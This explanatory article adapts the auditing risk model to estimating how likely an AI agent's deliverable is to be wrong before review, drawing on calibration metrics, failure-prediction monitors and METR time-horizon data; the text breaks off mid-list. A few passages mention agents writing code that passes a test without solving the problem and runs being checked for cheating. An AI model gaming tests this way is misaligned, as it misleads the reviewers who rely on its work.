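# Estimating the inherent error risk of an AI agent task before reviewing it

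## What is inherent risk, and what would it mean for an AI agent's task?

In auditing, inherent risk is how prone a figure in a company's accounts is to serious error, before considering the company's own checks on that figure. Auditors estimate it early because they cannot examine every transaction and have to choose where to look hardest.

People who review the work of AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is a language model together with the software (the scaffold) that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. The deliverable is what the agent submits for review, such as a code change, a report or a set of completed actions like a batch of customer refunds. A reviewer with thirty deliverables and one afternoon cannot check all of them closely. If some are much more likely to be wrong than others, and the reviewer can tell which before opening them, the reviewer can find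 more errors by checking those most closely.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk, as the PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines it, is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The PCAOB (Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, and a misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. For the bad outcome to happen, an error has to occur, the company's controls have to let it through, and the auditor has to miss it. The usual form of the model multiplies the three chances:

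audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a material error if the company had no relevant controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent the error or to catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss an error that the controls also missed. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats inherent and control risk as the company's risks, which exist whether or not an audit takes place. The auditor can change only detection risk, by choosing different tests, timing them differently or testing more items.

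The terms apply to agents with small changes. Inherent risk is the chance that a deliverable contains an error that matters, before accounting for any checks or review. Control risk is the chance that existing checks, such as automated tests, fail to prevent or catch such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer misses an error that got past those checks.

Suppose a reviewer will accept a 5% chance that a deliverable is wrong and gets through, and places no reliance on existing checks. The auditing equivalent appears in the IAASB's *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), from the staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the international standards. An auditor who does not plan to test the controls sets control risk at its maximum, 100%, and inherent risk is then the only risk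 left to set against detection risk. The allowable detection risk is 5% divided by the inherent risk:

- With an inherent risk of 20%, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25%. The reviewer can afford to miss one error in four.
- With an inherent risk of 60%, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.60 = about 8%. The reviewer can afford to miss one error in twelve.

The riskier deliverable therefore needs a much more searching review to reach the same target.

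Under the formula, an inherent risk of 4% requires no review because it is already below 5%. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, includes a worked table that marks similar cases as ones where the auditor may not need the planned test. The international rules are stricter. IAASB staff explain that the board considered whether auditors still needed to test every material class of transactions directly, and kept the requirement partly to guard against imperfect risk assessment. Reviewers of AI agents have at least as much reason to keep a minimum level of checking, because their risk estimates have a much shorter history.

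### Where the formula can mislead

Neither standard-setter treats the formula as exact. The PCAOB describes it as a general relationship that omits some relevant factors, and IFAC regards risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement that can't be measured precisely. Two problems with the multiplication matter especially for agents.

Critics object that multiplying the components implies they are independent, when in practice they depend on one another (Journal of Accountancy, *Research Summary 2*, 2000). The multiplication is valid without independence, provided each figure is conditional on the steps before it. Control risk therefore has to be the chance that controls fail given the errors that actually arise in this kind of work. If someone rates the controls by looking at the controls alone, the product can be wrong. Another article in the Journal of Accountancy argues that, of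 two firms with identical controls, control risk is higher at the one where material misstatements are inherently more likely.

The same could easily happen with software. Suppose a test suite misses half of the errors in routine code changes, and a reviewer assumes the same rate for a difficult change with an inherent risk of 60%. The combined risk before review is then 30%, which allows a detection risk of about 17%. If the suite actually misses 80% of the errors in difficult changes, the combined risk is 48%, which allows a detection risk of only about 10%.

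The other problem is what the 5% measures. Johnstone (2024) points out that the model gives the joint probability that an error occurs, survives the controls and gets past the auditor. Johnstone prefers to measure the probability that work contains an error given that the auditor has accepted it. Bayes' theorem connects the two, but they can differ a good deal. If the reviewer above never rejects good work, then out of 100 deliverables with an inherent risk of 20%, they accept 80 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about 6% of the accepted work is wrong. With an inherent risk of 60%, they accept 40 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about 11% is wrong. Both groups meet the 5% target as the formula defines it. To hold the error rate in accepted work at 5%, the allowable detection risk would have to fall to about 21% for the safer group and 3.5% for the riskier one, so the formula is more lenient when inherent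 risk is high. If the reviewer also rejects some good work by mistake, the limits are tighter still.

### How auditors judge inherent risk

Auditors assess inherent risk under the international standard ISA 315 (Revised 2019), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021. The previous version let them assess inherent and control risk together, as the accountancy body ICAEW notes, but the revision requires separate assessments. A combined rating of "low" can hide the fact that an account is very prone to error and relies on a control nobody has tested.

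The British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), places each risk on a "spectrum of inherent risk", from lower to higher, according to the likelihood and magnitude of a misstatement. Cash at a supermarket is likely to be misstated because people steal it, but the shops hold so little that the auditor would be unlikely to treat it as a significant risk, meaning one near the top of the spectrum. The example at the higher end is goodwill, the premium a company has paid for a business over the value of its identifiable assets, at a company that is negotiating to sell part of itself. Likelihood and magnitude may both be high because valuing goodwill takes judgement, the figures are uncertain and managers may want a particular answer. A risk can also rank high on the spectrum because of its magnitude alone.

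Auditors may still divide the spectrum into categories, as long as their testing responds to the assessment and to the reasons for it. Paul (2023), a technical manager at the accounting network Baker Tilly International, welcomed the spectrum in *Identifying and addressing risks of material misstatement* as a way to stop sorting risks into low, medium and high. Consistency is harder to achieve. IAASB staff report that one reason for the revision was that auditors had been inconsistent in the number and nature of the significant risks they identified.

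For agents, it helps to separate how likely an error is from how much harm it would do. Inherent risk here means only the chance of an error serious enough to matter. A refund to the wrong customer would count, but a clumsy sentence in an internal note would not. A reviewer considers the amount of harm separately, when converting the estimate of that chance into a rating and a review plan.

Inherent risk here refers to the whole deliverable, not to each claim in it. Auditors mostly assess risk at the level of the assertion, which is a single claim in the accounts, such as that the stock in the warehouse exists. They also ask whether small misstatements could be material together. A deliverable similarly contains many claims, and if a report has ten factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious error, it has an 18% chance of containing at least one such error. Estimates for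 single claims and for whole deliverables are therefore not interchangeable.

### The five factors and their counterparts

ISA 315 lists five inherent risk factors, which are characteristics that make a misstatement more likely or larger. The table pairs each factor with its closest counterpart in agent work.

| Factor | Example from auditing | Counterpart in agent work | Where the match is loose |
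|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Supplier rebates under many interrelated terms | Many dependent steps, tools or files | Work that is laborious for a person may be one short script for an agent |
| Subjectivity | Choice of a method for valuing property | Instructions that allow several reasonable results | The person who set the task can often settle the point; an accounting judgement may have no one to settle it |
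| Change | A new IT system or accounting rule | Software, data or rules that changed after the model's training; a new model or scaffold | Work can be new to the agent when nothing in the world has changed |
| Uncertainty | The cost of a pending lawsuit | Facts the agent cannot observe, such as future demand | An agent may also be unsure of things it could have looked up |
| Susceptibility to bias or fraud | Pressure to reach a profit target | Training or instructions that reward the appearance of success | The factor assumes managers with motives and opportunities; whether an agent has anything similar is disputed |

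Complexity is the inherent risk factor that applies best to agent tasks, although what is hard for an agent can differ from what is hard for a person. The bias factor applies least well. An agent can write code that passes a particular test without solving the problem, and a reviewer may reasonably treat that as a risk. But the auditing guidance focuses on pressures that an outsider can often see, such as a profit target or a required capital ratio, while the pressures on an agent come partly from its training, which a reviewer usually knows little about.

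The five leave out two predictors that matter a great deal for agents: the agent's track record and its stated confidence. The Financial Reporting Council lists past misstatements and a history of errors separately, as signs of risk across the accounts as a whole, and requires auditors who use information from earlier audits to evaluate whether it is still relevant and reliable. A success rate measured on last year's model needs the same evaluation. The closest equivalent in auditing to an agent's stated confidence is the interview with management. Auditors have to make such inquiries, but IFAC adds that believing managers are honest does not excuse the auditor from scepticism or from getting persuasive evidence.

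### Where inherent risk ends and control risk begins

In an audit, the company prepares the figures and applies controls to them, and the auditor can usually tell the two apart. They are harder to separate in an agent's work. A coding agent commonly writes a change, runs the tests and fixes the failures before it hands anything over, so it has already applied a control to the deliverable.

Published success rates usually describe that finished product, so they mix inherent and control risk. For example, an agent might make a serious error in half of its first drafts, then test its work and repair 60% of those errors without introducing new ones. Of every 100 drafts, 50 start out wrong and 20 are still wrong when the agent hands them over, so a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) would show a 20% failure rate. A reviewer who takes that 20% as inherent risk and then gives the agent credit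 for testing its own work counts the testing twice, multiplying by 40% again to get 8%. With a 5% target, this raises the allowable detection risk from the correct 25% to 62.5%, so the reviewer will do far too little checking.

From here on, we draw the line between inherent risk and controls at the point where the agent hands over its deliverable. Any checking the agent does before then, including running tests and revising its work, is part of producing the deliverable and so falls within inherent risk. Controls are checks on the deliverable from outside the agent, such as tests the agent did not have, a second model that inspects the result, or an approval rule that blocks certain actions. This convention leaves some control risk inside inherent risk, which a strict auditor might object to, but we accept it because almost nobody publishes failure rates for unchecked first drafts.

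Under this convention, a published failure rate measured while the agent could run tests does not transfer to a setting where it cannot. If the agent has already run a test suite and passed it, running the suite again on the same deliverable gives almost no further protection, so its control risk at that point is close to 100%. The benchmark's scoring is also a kind of review, with its own detection risk. If the scoring passes some faulty work, the published failure rate understates the inherent risk.

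### Before the start and after the handover

A reviewer can estimate inherent risk before the task starts, or after the deliverable arrives but before opening it. Before the task starts, the reviewer has the instructions, the tools and environment the agent will use, the agent's record on similar tasks, and perhaps an estimate of human time, which is how long a skilled person with little prior context would need. After the deliverable arrives, the reviewer also knows how long the run took, how many steps it needed, whether it stopped because it ran out of budget, how large the result is, and how confident the agent says it is.

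The early estimate can only reflect task-level difficulty, which is how often an agent fails a given task over repeated attempts. The later estimate can also pick up signs of run-level failure, which is when a particular attempt fails at a task the same agent sometimes completes. For example, if an agent completes a data-cleaning task in eight attempts out of ten, a reviewer can't tell from the instructions whether a particular attempt failed. But if that attempt took five times as many steps as usual, that might be a sign that it did.

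An estimate of inherent risk made before the agent starts can help someone decide whether to split the task up or give it to a person instead. After the handover, the remaining decision is how closely to check the work. Similarly, ISA 315 treats risk assessment as iterative and requires auditors to update it when new information turns up. For agents, the estimate of inherent risk ends when the reviewer opens the deliverable. It can use the number of steps in the agent's log, but reading the log for mistakes is already part of the review.

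### How to tell whether a predictor works

Researchers judge predictors of failure with four measures. A small invented example is enough to show all of them. Before review, a predictor gives five deliverables the following chances of being right:

| Deliverable | Stated chance of being right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right |
| B | 80% | right |
| C | 70% | wrong |
| D | 60% | right |
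| E | 30% | wrong |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to tell good work from bad. It equals the chance that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. The predictor orders five correctly but wrongly puts C above D, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Halving all five percentages would not change the AUROC, because only their order matters.

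**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor gives each of 20 deliverables an 80% chance of being right and 16 of them are, it is calibrated at that level. If only 10 are right, it is overconfident.

**Expected calibration error** summarizes calibration in one number. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With one bin above 50% and one below, A to D have an average stated chance of 75% and three of the four were right, so the gap is zero. E is alone in the lower bin, with a stated chance of 30% and an outcome of zero, so the gap is 0.30. The weighted average is 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 0.30 = 0.06. This figure is not very reliable for small samples, and it depends on the choice of bins.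 Moving the boundary to 75% raises it to 0.18 for the same five predictions.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. For these five deliverables it is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ÷ 5 = 0.158. Most of that comes from C, which was wrong although the predictor gave it a 70% chance of being right. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Someone who gave all five deliverables the average success rate of 60% would score 0.24. On work that is right 95% of the time, the same method would score 0.0475, so Brier scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare.

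A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for ranking. If 70 of 100 deliverables are right and a predictor gives each one a 70% chance of being right, its expected calibration error is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, and its Brier score is 0.21. Its ratings reflect only the base rate, the share of comparable tasks on which the agent fails. In the audit formula, every deliverable then has an inherent risk of 30% and an allowable detection risk of about 17%, so the reviewer checks them all equally hard, as they would if they knew only the base rate.

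Suppose another predictor rates each of the 70 good deliverables at 99% and each of the 30 bad ones at 98%. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but its expected calibration error, with all the ratings in one bin, is about 0.29. Its Brier score is also about 0.29, which is worse than that of the predictor that rates everything at 70% and cannot rank at all. A reviewer who put its ratings straight into the formula would calculate an inherent risk of 1% or 2% for every deliverable, under the 5% target, and would accept all 30 bad ones. Once the reviewer has enough past outcomes to see how often deliverables rated at 98% were good, they can correct the percentages and keep the ranking. Correcting the constant 70% would still leave every deliverable with the same rating.

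## How much of an agent's failure can be known in advance?

An estimate made before the agent starts can reflect only the task's difficulty, so its value depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If it always completes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, a reviewer who can tell which tasks are which can predict every outcome. But if it has a 50% chance of completing each task, no advance estimate can predict the outcomes better than a coin toss.

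Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the research non-profit METR, tracks the length of software tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

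If the agent completed each mixed task half the time, a random success and a random failure would both come from mixed tasks one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). A reviewer who knew which third each task belonged to would rank every other pair correctly and tie on these, giving an AUROC of 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. Despite this excellent score, every deliverable from a mixed task would still have an inherent risk of 50%, and the reviewer could not tell which ones were wrong.

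"Always" should also be read with caution, because METR runs each task only six times. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still succeed six times in a row 53% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) likewise notes that a task an agent solves one time in ten stays unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time. In the paper's tests of small coding agents, the baseline agent never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs. Modified versions then solved seven of the 83 at least once, about what chance alone could produce.

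### How much failure belongs to the task

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model ran the same task repeatedly, all its runs ended the same way in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human. The gap suggests that tasks that take humans the same time differ a good deal in how hard they are for an agent.

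*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites this result and shows how to measure those differences from the agreement between runs. If an agent runs twice on each task, at a task length where it succeeds half the time, both runs will succeed on 25% of the tasks when all are equally hard, and on 50% when the agent always or never solves each one. GPT-5's split into thirds would give about 42%. Runs might also agree because they shared a temporary condition, such as a server fault. Zhao compared runs launched close together with runs launched further apart and found no clear sign of this, although the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

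Other collections of repeated attempts split differently:

- Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models on 108 tasks that require many software tools, such as calendars and spreadsheets.
- *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on the rules of computer games.
- Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 real software issues.
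- Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes.

| Agent | Attempts counted | All succeed | Mixed | All fail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | 6 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% | METR |
| 22 models together | 3 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 65.0% | Lee |
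| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 15.3% | 36.1% | 48.6% | *GameLogicBench* |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 10.9% | 78.4% | 10.7% | Li and colleagues |

The mixed shares aren't directly comparable, because more attempts give an agent more chances to produce both a success and a failure. If its chance of success on a task is q, the chance of a mixed result in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. At q = 90%, the chance of a mixed result is 27% for three attempts and 88% for twenty.

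The share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks is a fairer comparison, because it does not grow with the number of attempts. It would be about two-thirds for GPT-5 in the example above. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this share on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model. An estimate based only on the task cannot explain more of the variation than this, and reaching that limit would require knowing each task's difficulty exactly.

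### Why identical attempts end differently

The rest of the variation comes from differences between attempts at the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent builds each step on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs word fragment by word fragment and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Turning off the deliberate randomness did not make the results repeatable, because rounding and parallel processing on the servers still produce small differences.

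Runs diverge early, but signs of failure tend to appear late. Lee examined tasks at which the same model had both succeeded and failed, and compared the tools it used with those common to other models' successful runs. The agent's first choice of tool did not predict the outcome. Successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable at the halfway point, and a difference emerged only about three-quarters of the way through.

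### What a high AUROC can hide

Several research groups have built monitors that predict, while an agent works, whether it will fail, often with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that much of this performance came from recognizing hard tasks. They calculated a pooled AUROC, which compares successes and failures from the whole collection of runs, and a within-task AUROC, which compares only successes and failures by the same agent on the same task.

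Their example uses two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Now imagine a predictor that ignores the attempts and gives every run its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easier task and the failure from the harder one. The predictor ranks these correctly.
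- In one pair, the success comes from the harder task and the failure from the easier one. The predictor gets this wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task. The predictor gives them equal scores, so each counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, but within each task it is 0.50. In general:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% in this example but shrinks quickly as a collection grows. With 250 tasks of each kind, w would be about 0.07%, so becoming perfect at spotting failing runs within a task would barely change a monitor's pooled score.

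The researchers then examined four collections of repeated attempts, mostly at coding tasks. The two main collections contain 67,000 and 80,000 runs. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the pooled scores compared different combinations of agent and task. The table shows results for three Llama-3 models using SWE-agent, a coding scaffold.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
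|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the model's other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task text and name of the code repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The first two predictors score 0.500 within tasks by design. The predictor in the first row uses no information from the current run, yet it matches the best published monitors. In the second row, the text of the task gave only a weak ranking without a record of earlier attempts.

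Early in a run, existing monitors were little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and matched its published pooled score, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Another, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. The researchers also tried to predict the outcome from the internal activations of two open models, and averaged about 0.51. For one of these models, they could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a smaller one.

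Run-level signs predicted failure better later in a run and in weaker agents. Among 17 models on LiveClawBench, a set of assistant tasks, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differed in more than ability, so this is only an association. If it holds, warning signs found in today's weaker agents may be of little use with better ones.

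*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same confusion in mathematical reasoning without tools. It reconstructed a published method for predicting from the first four tokens (word fragments) whether an answer will be correct. The reconstruction scored 0.849 when answers to all the problems were pooled, but 0.496 when answers were compared only with others to the same problem.

### Spending effort by task or by run

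An operator with a limited budget can use task-level estimates of difficulty to decide which tasks to attempt, or run-level estimates based on signs from a run to decide whether to stop it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs, with the aim of solving as many different tasks as possible within a token budget. Each time a policy picked a task, they randomly drew one of the recorded attempts at it, subtracted the tokens it had used from the budget and noted whether it had succeeded.

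Choosing which tasks to attempt worked well. One policy ranked 500 coding tasks by another model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens each task used. With 2 million tokens, it solved about 167 tasks, while trying the tasks in order solved 53. A policy that knew the true success rates solved 173. But the gain depends on having a relevant record. In another collection of tasks, using success rates from a different model and setup solved fewer tasks than starting with no record.

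Stopping runs early did not help on 250 held-out tasks. A policy that relied only on a monitor to stop doubtful runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that chose by task, and did no better than trying the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the task-based policy made no statistically clear difference, and the estimated effect was slightly negative at every budget.

A false alarm throws away a run that would have succeeded, so early stopping helps only if the monitor is accurate enough. In simulations of monitors of varying quality, it began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. When the monitor's mistakes fell mostly on harder tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. These thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget. In another collection of tasks, even a perfect monitor did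 not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

### What this means for allocating review

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test review effort, but their distinction also applies to it. A reviewer usually receives one deliverable from each of many tasks, so ranking the queue means comparing different tasks, which is what task-level estimates do best. In the Django example, ten of the 20 deliverables are wrong. If close checking catches every error, a reviewer with time to check ten closely would find about five errors by choosing at random, but nine by choosing the ten from the harder task. The tenth error is among the easier task's deliverables, and nothing known in advance distinguishes it from the nine correct ones.

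The gain in practice will probably be smaller. Pooled scores often mix strong and weak agents, which makes ranking easier. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) found that a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached a pooled AUROC of 0.715, only because some agents were better than others. A reviewer who deals with a single agent doesn't have this advantage. Benchmarks also include many tasks that are nearly hopeless for the agent, which people may avoid assigning in real work.

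The budget results do not apply directly to review, because the best policies spent tokens on the tasks most likely to succeed, while a reviewer should spend time on those most likely to have failed. The 0.84 to 0.93 threshold does not apply either. Stopping a good run destroys it, but checking a good deliverable too closely only wastes time, so a much weaker run-level signal could still be worth using. Such signals are also stronger once a run has finished, which is when the reviewer would use them.

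How much a finished run helps predict failure depends on what the reviewer already knows. On LiveClawBench, predictions based on the agent's other attempts at the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding information from the complete run raised this to 0.923 but did not improve the Brier score, so the ranking got a little better but the probabilities were no more accurate. Information from the run may matter more for a task with no earlier attempts, because the reviewer has less other evidence.

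There is little evidence about review itself. The closest is *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), which bases its predictions only on what is known when someone submits a code change. But it measures effort by the number of comments and the time until the change is merged. These show how much attention reviewers gave the change, not how much they would have needed to find its errors.

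## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

A record of earlier attempts ranks tasks well, but most real tasks have no such record. The most studied substitute is how long the task takes a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. It suggested that this is because agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

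### From timed people to a curve

METR's method has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
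2. METR runs the agent on the same task six times. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 minutes to 20 is as large as the step from 10 hours to 20.
4. METR reads the time horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it predicts success four times in five.

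In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. Rearranged to describe failure, it is:

odds of failure = (human time ÷ 50% horizon)^β

The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. The slope, β, sets how quickly risk rises with task length.

A reviewer who knows both horizons can calculate the slope, β. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 25 minutes the odds of failure are 20 to 80, or one quarter, so β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25), or about 0.81. Each doubling of human time then multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.81, or about 1.76. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but its curve illustrates the method. The last column uses the audit formula with a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks.

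| Human time | Predicted failure rate, GPT-5 | Allowable detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14% | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 22% |
| 1 hour | 34% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 61% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 7% |

The chance of failure grows more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict. GPT-5 fails half the time on tasks that take a human 2 hours 17 minutes. If it made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human time, it would fail 7% of 15-minute tasks and 91% of eight-hour tasks, but the fitted curve gives 14% and 74%. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which flattens the average curve.

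METR found that giving every agent the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than estimating a slope for each agent. So a reviewer can reuse one agent's slope for another and needs only the second agent's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting the curve bend, which helped mainly because difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

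### What counts as a long task

These curves measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that ran for twenty minutes may therefore have attempted a two-hour task, in which case the relevant failure rate is the one for two hours.

A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

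Suppose an agent like GPT-5 hands over ten unrelated 15-minute jobs in one package. As a single task of two and a half hours, the package has a predicted failure rate of 52%. But each job has a 14% chance of being wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. It makes more sense to rate the ten jobs separately, since the reviewer can accept some and reject others.

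Finally, human time assumes little prior context. METR notes that someone who does similar work every day would probably be faster, so a manager who estimates how long a task would take their own team is likely to guess too low. For a task that would take a capable newcomer two hours and a colleague who knows the code 30 minutes, GPT-5's predicted failure rate is 47%, but a manager who enters 30 minutes will get 22%.

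### Where the horizons stand

METR's original suite, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks. On that suite, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

The table shows how much the time horizons of frontier models grew, and how much less certain the estimates became as they did. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released soon afterwards, come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

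| Agent's model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

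This estimate of GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than the earlier one, mostly because METR changed the tasks. If the slope stayed the same, the longer horizon alone would lower the predicted failure rate for a one-hour task from 34% to 26%.

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is too wide to be much use for rating the risk of a day's work. If Opus 4.6 had the same slope as GPT-5, its predicted failure rate on an eight-hour task would be 42% with a 12-hour horizon, 58% with 5.3 hours and 15% with 66 hours. Cotra says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and their human completion times were more often guesses. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

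A few tasks can change such an estimate substantially. In a research note, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems that the model did very well on. Changing the type of curve changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task suite.

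### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

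The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so a reviewer's figures go out of date quickly. If the slope stays at 0.81, a model with twice the horizon of today's best model would be predicted to fail 36% of the time on a task that today's best model fails half the time.

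The same coverage reports two limits on using these figures to predict failure. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working-week figure depends largely on someone's judgement of how long the tasks would take. The human-time scale is also of little use for work that no program can score. METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff might use, and the staff found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", though, while every model from a year earlier had fallen clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

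A long coding task with a clear specification may therefore be safer than a short request for a research plan. A reviewer who judges their risk by length would rank them in the wrong order.

### Does length predict failure outside the benchmark?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, offers a test on real work. For the January 2026 report, Claude itself read records of past use, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether it had succeeded. Success fell as tasks got longer, as it does on METR's suite, but it reached 50% at different lengths:

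- about 2 hours on METR's tasks, for Claude Sonnet 4.5
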